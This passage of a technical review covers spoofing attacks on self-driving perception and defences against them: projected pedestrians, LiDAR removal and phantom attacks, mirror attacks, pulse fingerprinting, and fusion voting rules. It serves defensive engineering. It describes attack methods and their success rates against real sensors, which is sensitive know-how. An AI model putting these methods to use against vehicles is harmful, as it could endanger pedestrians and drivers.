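Two consecutive frames contain little depth information because the car has hardly moved between them. Comparing frames further apart gives a larger shift but adds some delay.

Suppose someone projects a pedestrian onto level asphalt. The picture is five metres long, with its feet 15 metres ahead of the car and its head 20 metres ahead. Software that takes the figure for a person standing upright at the position of the feet will calculate a height of

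*H* = *h*(1 − *Z*ᶠ/*Z*ʰ),

where *h* is the height of the camera above the road, and *Z*ᶠ and *Z*ʰ are the distances to the picture's feet and head. With the camera at 1.4 metres, *H* is 35 centimetres. The calculated height grows as the car approaches, and it reaches 70 centimetres when the feet are five metres away. A real person's height stays the same.

A check could therefore track a figure's calculated height and reject the figure if that height grows by more than the measurement error. It would use a series of bounding boxes from one camera and the distance travelled, which the car measures from its wheels. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the projected figure's head is only a third of a pixel out of place after one frame at 18 miles per hour. After seven frames, or 0.2 seconds, it is 2.3 pixels out of place, which a good tracker should be able to measure.

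These figures come from geometry alone. On a real road, bumps and braking tilt the camera, and a slope ahead changes the calculated height. The closest measured result comes from GhostBusters, whose depth network alone caught 15% of phantom signs using two frames. The method also fails when the car is stopped, because nothing in the picture shifts.

This kind of check has an advantage over software that estimates depth from a single picture. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes an attack that uses anamorphic art, which is distorted to look solid from a particular viewpoint, and reports a success rate above 90%. Such an image can have convincing shading and perspective in one frame, but when the car moves, every point of the image still shifts like a point on the road surface.

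The most dangerous mistake would be to reject a person lying on the road as a projection. Like a projected picture, a fallen person extends along the road, and the body is only 25 to 35 centimetres high. Over the same seven frames, the movement of a point on the body 25 centimetres above the road would differ by about 1.5 pixels from that of a point on a flat picture. That is a small margin for deciding whether to drive on, so the check would need more frames or a sharper camera before it should be allowed to overrule the pedestrian detector.

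### Checking whether an object moves like its label

The box around a pedestrian changes over time in a different way from the box around a car. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes and tests PercepGuard, a check that uses this difference. A neural network receives only the sequence of boxes around an object and predicts what kind of object it is. If the detector labels the object a pedestrian but the boxes move like those of a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

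PercepGuard's network reads the last ten frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second, according to *FlyTrap* (2025), which describes an attack on camera systems that follow a target. *FlyTrap* also cites results from PercepGuard's developers, who reported that the check caught 99% of attacks and raised a false alarm in 5% of ordinary cases.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, a fleet that meets ten million real obstacles a day would reject 500,000 of them. PercepGuard therefore can't be allowed to dismiss obstacles by itself, although its alarm could count as one piece of evidence among several.

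PercepGuard also performed worse when other researchers tested it. *Fight Fire with Fire* ran it on 147 sequences in which an attack made a detector label cars as pedestrians, and it reached an F1 score of 0.781. This score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect. The error rates reported by PercepGuard's developers would give a score of about 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary objects.

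Attacks that keep the motion believable get past PercepGuard almost every time. *FlyTrap* designed its attack to match the expected motion, and PercepGuard detected only 2.8% of cases, below its false-alarm rate on ordinary objects. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifted the bounding boxes only slightly, and PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 scenes.

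Smooth motion does not prove that an object is where it appears to be. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed camouflage pattern looked different as the viewing angle changed, so the perceived 3D box drifted steadily from frame to frame and the planning software braked for no reason.

A related check looks for objects whose labels change between frames. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) gave a language model seven frames of driving data. In one case the detector reported a stop sign for three frames and a speed-limit sign from the fourth, and the model detected the contradiction. This check helps when an attack starts after the car has identified the object. It would miss a projected pedestrian, because the detector labels it "pedestrian" from the moment it appears.

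### Asking a vision-language model about the scene

A vision-language model takes images together with a written question and answers in words. Its training gives it some general knowledge, for example that billboards carry pictures and that trucks sometimes transport traffic lights. This knowledge could help against accidental phantoms such as the moon.

In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) present SAVANT, a method that works on a single image. A model first describes the street, the signs and signals, the movable objects, and the weather and light. It then uses the image and these descriptions to decide whether the scene is normal or anomalous. This takes five queries and, with the Gemini model the researchers used, 17.8 seconds. A car at 18 miles per hour travels 143 metres in that time.

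The researchers then used SAVANT's outputs, many of them corrected by people, to train a much smaller model that classifies an image with one query in 0.08 seconds. On a test set of 1,020 real driving images, half of them normal, it found 90.8% of the anomalous scenes and classified 93.8% of all images correctly. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.2% of the normal scenes.

At that rate, if one scene in 10,000 is anomalous, the model will raise about 350 false alarms for every correct one.

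A correct alarm doesn't mean that anything in the scene is fake. Brusnicki and colleagues' examples of anomalies include a stop sign on a billboard, but also police cars crossing the road diagonally. If the car ignored the objects in every anomalous scene, it would drive towards the police cars. The model's error rates therefore don't show how often a car would reject real objects or accept phantoms. At most, the model could select scenes for a slower or more specific check of each object.

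Asking a more specific question might help. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) has a model list up to three visual cues, including unnatural shadows and textures, and then judge whether a driver could plausibly encounter the scene, answering yes or no with a confidence from 1 to 5. Unfortunately, a plausible scene can still contain a phantom. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o classed a stop sign on a billboard as normal and explained that it was a useful safety reminder. That explanation makes sense for a person reading the billboard, but a car could still brake for the sign.

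Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, avoid this problem by having a model choose whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The model bases its choice on 2.5 seconds of video that ends before the car's final reaction. A second step compares the choice with what the car did. When a car stopped on a highway for a stop sign painted on an overhead billboard, the model had chosen "continue", so the monitor reported an anomaly.

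On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 77.3% of the wrong reactions and wrongly flagged 12% of the correct ones. A variant in which people had marked the best moment for the decision caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Half of this variant's errors came from one group of 31 clips with a mural on the road, of which it judged only 10 correctly. This suggests that it may also do poorly on pictures projected onto asphalt.

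The same variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre graphics chip, which is far too slow to decide whether a car should brake. It also assesses a reaction that has already happened. It would be more useful for reviewing recordings of unexplained braking. Adejumo and colleagues processed several clips at once and finished one about every ten seconds, so a single chip could review more than 8,000 a day. The results would need to be confirmed on real footage before the variant was used this way.

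Vision-language models also have weaknesses. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) is one of a growing number of papers on attacks against the models used for driving.

### One projected pedestrian in front of each check

The table covers the earlier example of the five-metre picture, 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 18 miles per hour with a camera running at 30 frames per second. It is night, and the figure stands still. The results are estimates based on how each check works, since none of the experiments above tested this case.

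| Check | Frames needed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GhostBusters as published | None | Doesn't run, because it examines only road signs |
| GhostBusters retrained on pedestrians | 2 | Fires on surface and light; context is little help, since people do stand on roads |
| Calculated height in one frame | 1 | Fires, because nobody stands 35 centimetres tall; may also fire for a person lying down |
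| Growth of the calculated height | About 7 | Fires on a level road if the tracking is accurate |
| PercepGuard | 10 | Probably doesn't fire |
| SAVANT's small model | 1, plus 0.08 seconds | Uncertain; an alarm would apply to the whole scene |
| Adejumo and colleagues' monitor | 20 sampled frames over 2.5 seconds | Too late; the car would have travelled 20 metres before the analysis began |

PercepGuard is the least certain entry. Over ten frames, the picture's bounding box would become 36% taller and 19% wider, while the box of a person standing still would grow by 19% in both height and width. A network trained on flat pictures might learn to recognise this difference. But PercepGuard's network was trained on the movement of real pedestrians and cars, and a walking pedestrian's box also changes shape with every step, so it may not flag the picture.

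The retrained GhostBusters and the seven-frame height check should run together, because wet asphalt or a dim projector could weaken the surface and light cues that GhostBusters uses without changing the geometry that the height check uses. Running both would not necessarily delay braking for a real person. In the screen test, the Model X needed up to 416 milliseconds, or about 12 frames at this camera's rate, to detect every sign. If the pedestrian detector takes about as long, both checks could finish within that time.

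Before letting either check overrule the detector, the team has to know how often that check would reject a real person on the ground. Recordings from normal traffic will contain very few such people, so the team would have to lay dummies on a closed track at night, in different clothes and positions, and drive towards them.

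## Building checks for LiDAR

Before a fleet can use LiDAR to check its cameras, it has to protect the LiDAR from spoofing. Since 2015, researchers have alternated between attacking LiDARs and proposing fixes, and they have measured the effects of most of these attacks and fixes. Much of this research since 2023 comes from Kentaro Yoshioka's laboratory at Keio University in Japan, which worked on the main laser attacks and several defences. This makes the results easier to compare, but they also depend on one group's choice of sensors and test conditions.

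### False points and the first software checks

The first attack, in 2015, sent a LiDAR's own pulses back to it and created at least 200 false points, though none closer to the car than the attacker's device. By 2017 attackers could choose the distance by synchronising their own laser with the sensor's scan, but they could create only about ten false points. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) recount this history in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* and report that the next two attacks created 60 points in 2019 and 200 in 2020.

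*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes experiments that fed recorded false points into Baidu's Apollo software. Sixty points were not enough on their own to make Apollo detect an obstacle in any of the experiments, partly because they covered only eight degrees of the horizontal view. To succeed, the attackers had to compute a pattern of points that exploited a weakness in Apollo's neural network. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) presented an attack that needed no knowledge of the network, together with a defence.

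That defence tests for occlusion, which means checking whether an object hides whatever is behind it. Suppose a LiDAR's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. The back of a car ten metres ahead, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, then intercepts about 1,000 beams. If a phantom car consists of 200 points, about 800 beams pass straight through it and return from the road and buildings behind. A real car returns this few points only if it is far away or partly hidden by something in front, and the point cloud shows either condition.

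Real objects with gaps are a problem for this check. A bicycle or a wire fence lets most beams through, so a threshold chosen for cars could reject a cyclist.

Bouferroum and colleagues list two later checks that also read the finished point cloud. Shadow-Catcher (2021) examines the ground behind an object, where a real object leaves a patch without points. For a sensor at height *h* and an object of height *H* at distance *d*, the patch has a length of

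*L* = *dH*/(*h* − *H*).

With the sensor 1.9 metres above the ground, the car in the example casts a shadow 37.5 metres long. A sparse phantom leaves ground points inside that shadow. The other check, ADoPT (2023), compares successive scans. After the software allows for the self-driving car's movement, the points on a parked vehicle should stay in place, but false points may shift between scans.

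A fleet could receive all three checks as ordinary software. But the checks rely on flaws in the phantom, and attackers have learned to avoid some of them. In the study by Sato and colleagues, an improved device placed 6,500 false points across 83 degrees with a 99% success rate, and could draw cars, pedestrians and letters. A LiDAR that reports one echo per pulse loses the real echo when it records a false one, so a phantom that dense would let few beams through and would cast a shadow. It would probably pass the occlusion and shadow checks.

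This degree of control worked on only one of the nine LiDARs in the study, the Velodyne VLP-16. Most earlier experiments had also used this older model.

### Hiding real objects

Removal attacks developed more slowly. In 2017, a continuous laser beam hid a metal plate about 42 centimetres across for less than four seconds. By early 2023, attackers who synchronised with the scan could move about 4,000 points. They shifted an object's points far away, or so close to the sensor that the driving software discarded them.

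The three software checks can't detect a missing object directly. The object's shadow on the ground may remain, so a team could write software that searches for shadows without objects. But wet asphalt and very dark surfaces also return few echoes, so such a search would probably raise many false alarms.

### Randomised timing and pulse fingerprinting

Attacks that control false points precisely depend on knowing when the LiDAR will fire. Many newer sensors, including five of the six that Sato and colleagues studied, randomly vary this timing slightly from pulse to pulse. If the attacker's guess is wrong by 100 nanoseconds, the false point lands 15 metres from its intended position.

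In the sensors that researchers could measure, pulse fingerprinting works by firing two pulses for each point and changing the interval between them. If the LiDAR has just sent a pair 300 nanoseconds apart, it accepts only echoes about 300 nanoseconds apart.

Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with one another. A firmware update could increase the variation on sensors whose electronics allow it. A fleet with VLP-16s, which fire in a fixed pattern, would probably need new sensors.

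Sato and colleagues released their study in March 2023 and presented the final version in February 2024. Their main finding for newer sensors was that an attacker can hide objects without matching the LiDAR's timing. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses at a much higher rate than the LiDAR's own. The sensor records these instead of the real echoes, and the points scatter to random distances. The attack could displace more than 5,000 points in an area of ten by ten metres, and outdoors it hid five cars from Apollo's detector. It removed objects from most of the newer LiDARs tested, including sensors with randomised timing.

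Fingerprinting worked much better, and the attack succeeded against it only 2.1% of the time. Sato and colleagues informed seven LiDAR suppliers and three self-driving companies, and five of them were investigating the report by the time of the presentation.

Hayakawa, Sato and colleagues (2024) presented *An Adaptive High Frequency Removal Attack to Bypass Pulse Fingerprinting* at a symposium in San Diego on 26 February 2024, in the same city and week as the presentation of fingerprinting itself. Most of them had also worked on the earlier study.

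The adaptive attack exploits the tolerance of the acceptance rule. A receiver can't demand a perfect match, because it measures the interval with some error. If it accepts deviations up to *T*ₐ and false pulses arrive at a spacing of *T*ₛ, the attack's chance of success is roughly

min(1, *T*ₐ/*T*ₛ).

A firmware update may be able to halve the tolerance, which would halve the chance of a match for the same pulses. Adding pulses to each fingerprint is harder. Twice as many pulses would double the laser's average power, which eye-safety limits may not permit, and weakening the pulses to compensate would shorten the sensor's range.

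### The attack on a moving car

The full results appeared a year later, in February 2025, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues first tested the adaptive attack on two stationary sensors with fingerprinting, the Hesai AT128 and XT32. Within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, the attack removed 100% of the points on one sensor and 96% on the other, while the older attack removed at most about 20%. Outdoors, Apollo's detector missed a car 12 metres from the XT32 in 98% of scans over 15 seconds.

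They then tested both attacks from the roadside while a person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h. The device tracked the car from as far as 110 metres. The pedestrian stood two metres outside the lane for safety.

The paper's most prominent result, a success rate of at least 96% down to 20 metres, comes from the older attack on a Livox Horizon, which has no fingerprinting. The adaptive attack on the AT128 gave less consistent results. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian, assuming a successful attack means a missed detection. The attack figures are for 60 km/h.

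| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, without and with the older attack | AT128 with fingerprinting, without and with the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% and 100% | 0% and 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% and 100% | 0% and 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% and 100% | 30% and 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% and 100% | 47% and 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% and 96% | 51% and 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% and 85% | 50% and 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% and 85% | 68% and 27% |

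Beyond 40 metres, the adaptive attack clearly defeated the fingerprint. Between 20 and 30 metres it made no measurable difference, because the detector missed the pedestrian in half the scans anyway. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker results at short range mainly to their own equipment, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's light and so didn't start the attack.

The lost distance still matters because a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus another eight if the software takes half a second to react. The detector found the pedestrian in every scan from 50 to 70 metres away when there was no attack, but under attack the car would have had to rely on a detection at little more than its stopping distance.

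No driving software controlled the car in the fast runs. In a separate test, the open-source program Autoware.ai drove a small vehicle with an older LiDAR towards an inflatable car at 5 km/h. The vehicle stopped seven metres short without an attack, but hit the inflatable car when the older removal attack was running.

In the experiments, the device also kept a phantom wall at a fixed place on the road while the car approached at 60 km/h, with an average of 1,016 false points at distances of 20 to 30 metres. ADoPT relies on false points moving inconsistently, so a wall that stays in place gives it less inconsistency to detect. Autoware.ai stopped for such a wall at 15 km/h. This attack requires a predictable firing pattern, so randomised timing should prevent it.

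The attack device cost about $2,300, and the laboratory instruments cost about $10,000 more. Before publication, Sato and colleagues informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight self-driving companies. One car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate.

### Why the finished point cloud can't restore an echo

The high-frequency attacks are fairly easy to notice because they replace walls, cars and road with scattered points. Sato and colleagues suggest detecting them by measuring the entropy, or disorder, of the point cloud. A fleet could receive this check as a software update, and it is a sensible first LiDAR check to build because it covers both the older attack and the adaptive one. It needs testing in heavy rain, snow and spray, which also scatter points.

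Detecting an attack that hides a pedestrian doesn't restore the pedestrian to the point cloud. For each pulse, the receiver records the full waveform, which is the strength of the returning light over time. The sensor converts the timing of one peak, usually the strongest, into a distance and discards the rest of the waveform. If a false pulse produced that peak, the point cloud contains a false distance for that beam and not the true one.

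In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) tried two standard filters that delete isolated points. Both removed some of the noise, but neither recovered the structure of any object. Software can extrapolate from scans made before the attack, which may work for a parked car but can't help with a child who runs into the road after the attack has started.

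The car's position is easier to protect than its view of other objects. Many vehicles locate themselves by matching LiDAR scans against a map or earlier scans, and false points can make the calculated position drift. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., March 2026) showed that this attack works even in cities and buildings, where there are many real features to match. The paper's defence compares the LiDAR's estimate with dead reckoning, which calculates movement from inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. It detects the attack and reduces the drift. Vehicles commonly carry these sensors already, so this defence can also be added with a software update. However, dead reckoning accumulates errors, so it can replace the LiDAR's estimate only for a limited time.

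### Working on the signal before the points exist

To recover a lost echo, a defence has to use data from before the sensor discards that echo. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, published in 2025, that examines raw time-of-flight data in the frequency domain, which shows how strongly a signal repeats at each rate. A rapid train of attack pulses can leave a regular pattern there that ordinary surroundings don't produce. The detector can raise an alarm, but it can't restore the lost echoes. A fleet could install it as software if its LiDARs already output the raw measurements, and would otherwise need new firmware.

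The reconstruction method that Yoshida and colleagues published in April 2026 uses the full waveform, which usually still contains the real echo beneath stronger attack pulses. The method can separate them because many modern LiDARs fire several lasers at once. An attacker's beam is wider than the sensor and reaches all the receivers together, so the same false pulses appear in every waveform. The real echoes differ because each laser hits a different spot.

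Subtracting the average of the simultaneous waveforms left so many false pulses that it recovered less than half of the points in simulated attacks on two public driving datasets. Yoshida and colleagues instead trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to label each moment of a waveform as background, real echo or attack pulse. The program blanks out the attack pulses and takes the highest remaining peak. With at least four lasers firing together, it placed 83% to 90% of the points within half a metre of their true distance, compared with about 3% without a defence.

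For tests with a real laser, the group and a LiDAR manufacturer built a sensor that could output its waveforms. The attack reduced the detectors' accuracy almost to zero. After reconstruction, the best detector found 92% of the hidden vehicles when the LiDAR was stationary and 73% in driving scenes at speeds up to 30.5 km/h. The group had no attack-free recordings of the driving scenes, so the detector might have missed some of the remaining 27% even without an attack.

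PULSAR-Net was trained only on simulated attacks, which is encouraging for a fleet that can't stage real ones everywhere. But it doesn't transfer equally well to every sensor. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, it recovered 82% of the points, compared with 59% when the datasets were swapped.

Most fleets would need new sensors to use full-waveform reconstruction. Updating the car's software isn't enough, because ordinary LiDARs don't release the waveforms, and firmware that released them might overload the sensor's connection. A scan of 32 by 1,800 beams with 800 time steps each contains 46 million values. At one byte per value and ten scans a second, that is about 460 megabytes per second, while a gigabit network cable carries 125. The neural network could run inside the sensor instead, but Yoshida and colleagues needed a high-end desktop graphics card to process 32 scans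 a second.

### A fingerprint with two random values

Nonaka and colleagues, also at Keio, presented a LiDAR chip in October 2026 that strengthens the fingerprint itself. For each measurement *k*, the sensor chooses not only a random interval Δ*t*ₖ between its two pulses but also a random ratio *r*ₖ between their strengths. It accepts a returning pair with interval Δ*t* and ratio *r* only if

|Δ*t* − Δ*t*ₖ| ≤ *τ* and |*r* − *r*ₖ| ≤ *ε*,

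where *τ* and *ε* are the tolerances for measurement error.

The ratio of the two pulses' strengths is a useful second value to check, alongside the interval between them, because distance and dark surfaces don't change it. Suppose the sensor sends pulses with strengths of 5 and 3. Both travel the same path and hit the same target, so a dark coat weakens them equally and the ratio stays at 5:3. False pulses of equal strength have a ratio of 1:1, and the receiver rejects them even if the interval matches. This check works only while the receiver measures strength accurately, which it can't do if the attacker's light saturates it.

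In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the high-frequency attack from the 2024 study destroyed every measurement when the new fingerprint was turned off. With the fingerprint turned on, 73% of the points survived and the pedestrian reappeared in the point cloud. PULSAR-Net's result for driving scenes is also 73%, but that is a percentage of vehicles, not points.

Nonaka and colleagues emulated the defence by scanning the scene twice under attack, at two laser strengths, and applying the acceptance rule to the recordings afterwards. They haven't yet shown the chip sending a random pair and judging its echo in real time. They tested indoors and didn't include the adaptive attack that had defeated timing fingerprints on the road. An attacker who also varied the strength of the false pulses would occasionally match the ratio, but nobody has measured how often.

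A fleet would need new sensors to use this defence. The laser driver has to change the pulse strength within microseconds, which Nonaka and colleagues say conventional laser drivers can't do, and the receiver has to measure that strength precisely.

Like simpler fingerprints, this one doesn't stop attacks that relay the sensor's own pulses, as the first attack did in 2015. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks need a separate defence.

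### Mirrors and a defence in software

A mirror relays a LiDAR's pulses without any electronics. Yahia and colleagues first described mirror attacks on self-driving cars in 2025 and published the work at a USENIX symposium in 2026. They used flat mirrors that cost tens of dollars to create a phantom obstacle, and a real vehicle braked for it.

Bouferroum and colleagues tested the older software checks on recordings of this attack. The occlusion check and ADoPT missed all 191 phantoms, and Shadow-Catcher couldn't distinguish them from real vehicles. Each phantom is an optical image of a real object, so it has the right shape and moves smoothly. The opaque mirror also blocks the beams that would otherwise expose the empty space behind it.

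MirrorGuard, which Bouferroum and colleagues published in November 2026, first looks for mirrors by picking out large, flat, upright surfaces that appear unusually bright in the LiDAR data. It then searches for objects that appear behind one of these surfaces and within its outline, where no direct beam could reach. The program also measures brightness, because the light loses strength each time it hits the mirror. A mirror that reflected 40% of the light would return only 16% after two reflections, and the recorded phantoms were 14% to 17% as bright as their surroundings. When the evidence persists for several scans, usually at least four, MirrorGuard deletes the phantom's points.

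In nine recordings made with a real mirror and LiDAR, the filter removed 96.3% of the phantom's points. In 20 simulated drives with Autoware, it kept the car from ever stopping for the phantom.

The team also measured what happened to real objects:

| Test | Real data lost |
|---|---|
| All points that weren't part of a phantom, nine mirror recordings | 483 of 22.9 million |
| Such points in the region behind a suspected mirror | 48 of 33,906 |
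| Real objects that a detector found before filtering | 21 of 3,296 |
| Points at object height in the car's path, two city drives without an attack | 0 of 64,006 |
| Simulated drives without an attack, 4,844 scans | None |
| Pedestrian standing next to a phantom, simulated | Up to 7.2% of the person's points |

The most important figure for safety is the loss of 21 objects, or 0.6%. That rate would be far too high for a fleet that meets millions of obstacles a day, but it comes from recordings with a mirror in them, and tracking can bridge a gap of a scan or two. The city drives are closer to normal service, but their 459 scans cover only about 46 seconds at ten scans a second, which is too short to reveal an error that occurs once a week.

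MirrorGuard can also delay real objects without deleting them. While it gathers evidence, it holds back the points in suspicious directions, on average 4.9% of a scan. These points reached the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. A real pedestrian in one of those directions would appear as late as a phantom, and a car at 30 km/h travels 6.1 metres in 0.73 seconds.

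Higher speeds leave less time to confirm a phantom. In simulation, MirrorGuard handled every drive at 20 and 30 km/h. At 35 km/h, it missed the phantom in one of five drives at each of two mirror angles, because the phantom was visible for only three scans. The real recordings were made at about 8 km/h.

A fleet could receive MirrorGuard as software. The filter sets two of its thresholds from the first six seconds of a drive, so it doesn't need newly labeled data for each type of LiDAR. It doesn't protect against curved or moving mirrors, or against mirrors that hide objects.

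MirrorGuard should be tested on glass before release because it assumes that a suspected mirror is opaque, but LiDAR pulses can pass through a window. A person waiting behind the glass wall of a bus shelter appears behind a flat surface and within its outline, and the glass dims the pulse in both directions. If the glass is also bright enough to be mistaken for a mirror, the filter could delete a real pedestrian. Bouferroum and colleagues report no wrong removals in the car's path as it drove past a row of shopfronts, but leave a dedicated test of glass facades and wet roads to future work.

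## Checking one sensor against another

A LiDAR with its own spoofing checks can help a car detect projected images that fool its cameras, because a pedestrian projected onto asphalt has no height for the LiDAR to measure. How much it helps depends on how the car's software combines data from the two sensors.

### Where the sensors' data come together

Early fusion combines raw data or simple features before any detector runs. For example, the software can add the visual features of the matching camera pixel to each LiDAR point and pass the result to a single detector. Mid-level fusion processes each sensor's data in its own network and merges the intermediate results. Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and compares the lists of objects they produce.

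Most recent camera-radar designs use mid-level fusion, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Late fusion is easier to extend but can lose fine detail about how the sensors' data fit together.

Late fusion helps with spoofing checks because it preserves each sensor's result. If the camera's list contains a pedestrian and the LiDAR's list doesn't, a check can act on the difference. In an early-fusion network, the same disagreement may appear only as a slightly lower confidence score. An update can work around this by running a small LiDAR-only detector alongside the fused one, though that takes processor time.

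### What four voting rules do to the two errors

Suppose a camera, a LiDAR and a radar each vote on whether an obstacle is present. The error rates in this example are invented. The camera misses 2% of real obstacles, the LiDAR 1% and the radar 5%. When something harmless could pass for an obstacle, such as a poster or a stray reflection, the camera reports an obstacle 10% of the time, the LiDAR 2% and the radar 5%.

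If any sensor's report suffices, the car rejects a real obstacle only when all three sensors miss it. With independent errors, the probability is

0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00001, or 0.001%.

But the car accepts a phantom unless all three sensors dismiss it, which gives

1 − 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.162, or about 16%.

The table compares this rule with three others. "Fooled" means that an attacker makes the sensor report the phantom every time.

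| Rule | Real obstacles rejected | Phantoms accepted, no attack | Phantoms accepted, camera fooled | Phantoms accepted, LiDAR fooled | Phantoms accepted, both fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor suffices | 0.001% | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LiDAR counts double, two votes needed | 0.07% | 2.5% | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority | 0.17% | 0.8% | 6.9% | 14.5% | 100% |
| All must agree | 7.8% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

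Requiring all sensors to agree gives the best protection against phantoms, but a fleet that meets ten million real obstacles a day would reject about 780,000 of them. The majority rule would reject about 17,000, and "any sensor suffices" about 100. Unanimity also makes removal attacks easy, since an attacker can hide a pedestrian from the car by hiding him from the LiDAR alone. Under the majority rule, the camera and radar would still detect the pedestrian together in 93% of cases, which is enough for the car to accept the detection.

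Giving the LiDAR two votes is a simple way to weight sensors by reliability. A more exact method derives the weights from the error rates. If a sensor misses a share *m* of real obstacles and reports a share *f* of phantoms, reporting an object adds ln((1 − *m*)/*f*) to the object's score, and failing to report it adds ln(*m*/(1 − *f*)), which is negative for any useful sensor. The car accepts the object if the total exceeds a threshold. With the rates above, a LiDAR report adds 3.9 and a camera report adds 2.3. A threshold of −4 produces the same decisions as the double vote.

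Calculating the weights allows them to change with conditions. In clear weather, the score falls by 3.8 when the camera detects no obstacle. If fog makes the camera miss half of all obstacles, the score should fall by only 0.6. The disadvantage is that an attacker gains most by fooling the sensor with the largest weight, as the column for a fooled LiDAR shows.

### Why the sensors' errors aren't independent

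Multiplying error rates assumes that sensors make mistakes independently. Fog breaks this assumption because it weakens cameras and LiDARs together. Suppose 2% of driving takes place in fog, where the camera misses 50% of obstacles and the LiDAR 30%, while the radar still misses 5%. The majority rule then rejects 17.5% of real obstacles in fog and 0.51% overall, but multiplying the sensors' average miss rates would give an overall estimate of 0.27%. Under the "any sensor suffices" rule, the true rate of rejecting real obstacles would be about seven times the estimate.

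At night, the camera can miss an obstacle that the LiDAR detects clearly. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which examines mirror attacks on LiDARs, warns that a simple consistency check would then discard a valid LiDAR detection as a phantom.

Without an attack, the camera and LiDAR in the example would both report the same phantom in 0.2% of cases. An attacker who controls both signals can make the sensors agree at will, so their errors are no longer independent. A team therefore shouldn't use error rates from ordinary traffic to estimate how well a fusion rule resists attacks.

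### Why the camera often prevails

The Model X braked for a projected pedestrian even though it had a radar, and Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla preferred needless braking to missing a real pedestrian. A designer might make that choice because a car that brakes only when its camera and radar agree misses more real obstacles. At the invented error rates, it would fail to brake for 6.9% of them, compared with 2% for the camera alone.

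A trained fusion network can give more weight to camera data even if nobody programs it to. In the object detectors that Zhou, Wu and colleagues studied, the software commonly identifies possible objects in the camera image, then keeps only the radar points that match them. Some designs rely mainly on the camera when reliable radar data is missing. A projected pedestrian produces no radar echo, but nothing in such a design makes the network treat the missing echo as evidence that the pedestrian isn't real.

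Zhou, Wu and colleagues measured this dependence by testing five camera-radar models on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and altering the data from one sensor at a time. Two of the models, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate depth. The detection score in the table is mean average precision, which is higher when a model finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones.

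| Change to the data | RADIANT's detection score | CRN's detection score | Largest rise in average depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest vertical blur in the camera image | −25% | −25% | +412% |
| 70% of radar points removed | −3% | −3% | +4% |
| False radar points added, equal to 50% of the originals | −2% | −7% | +2% |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | −4% | −8% | +21% |

The camera changes were blur and lens distortion, so the results don't show how these models respond to projections. If a detector loses only 3% of its score when most of the radar points disappear, the radar contributes little to its decisions and probably wouldn't keep it from reporting a phantom in the image.

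Adding LiDAR doesn't necessarily protect a vehicle from attacks on its camera. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes attacks that changed the camera's view but not the LiDAR data. In these attacks, some camera-LiDAR models failed to detect a vehicle with a printed patch attached to it.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues recommend that future systems estimate each sensor's reliability and check that the sensors are consistent with each other. In a deployed fleet, this check may be easier to run outside the fusion network. A missing radar echo can then count as evidence of a projection without engineers having to retrain the whole detector.

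### False LiDAR points behind a real car

A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly. The box around a car in the image corresponds to a pyramid in space with its tip at the camera, and the car could be anywhere along it. In a frustum attack, named after the term for a section of such a pyramid, the attacker creates false LiDAR points in line with a real car, in front of it or behind it. The camera still shows a car in that direction, so the fusion software may match the camera's detection to the false points.

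In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues compared this attack with ordinary LiDAR spoofing, which ignores the camera's data. Ordinary spoofing generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three fusion algorithms. A fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. Fusion therefore provides real protection against an attacker who ignores the camera.

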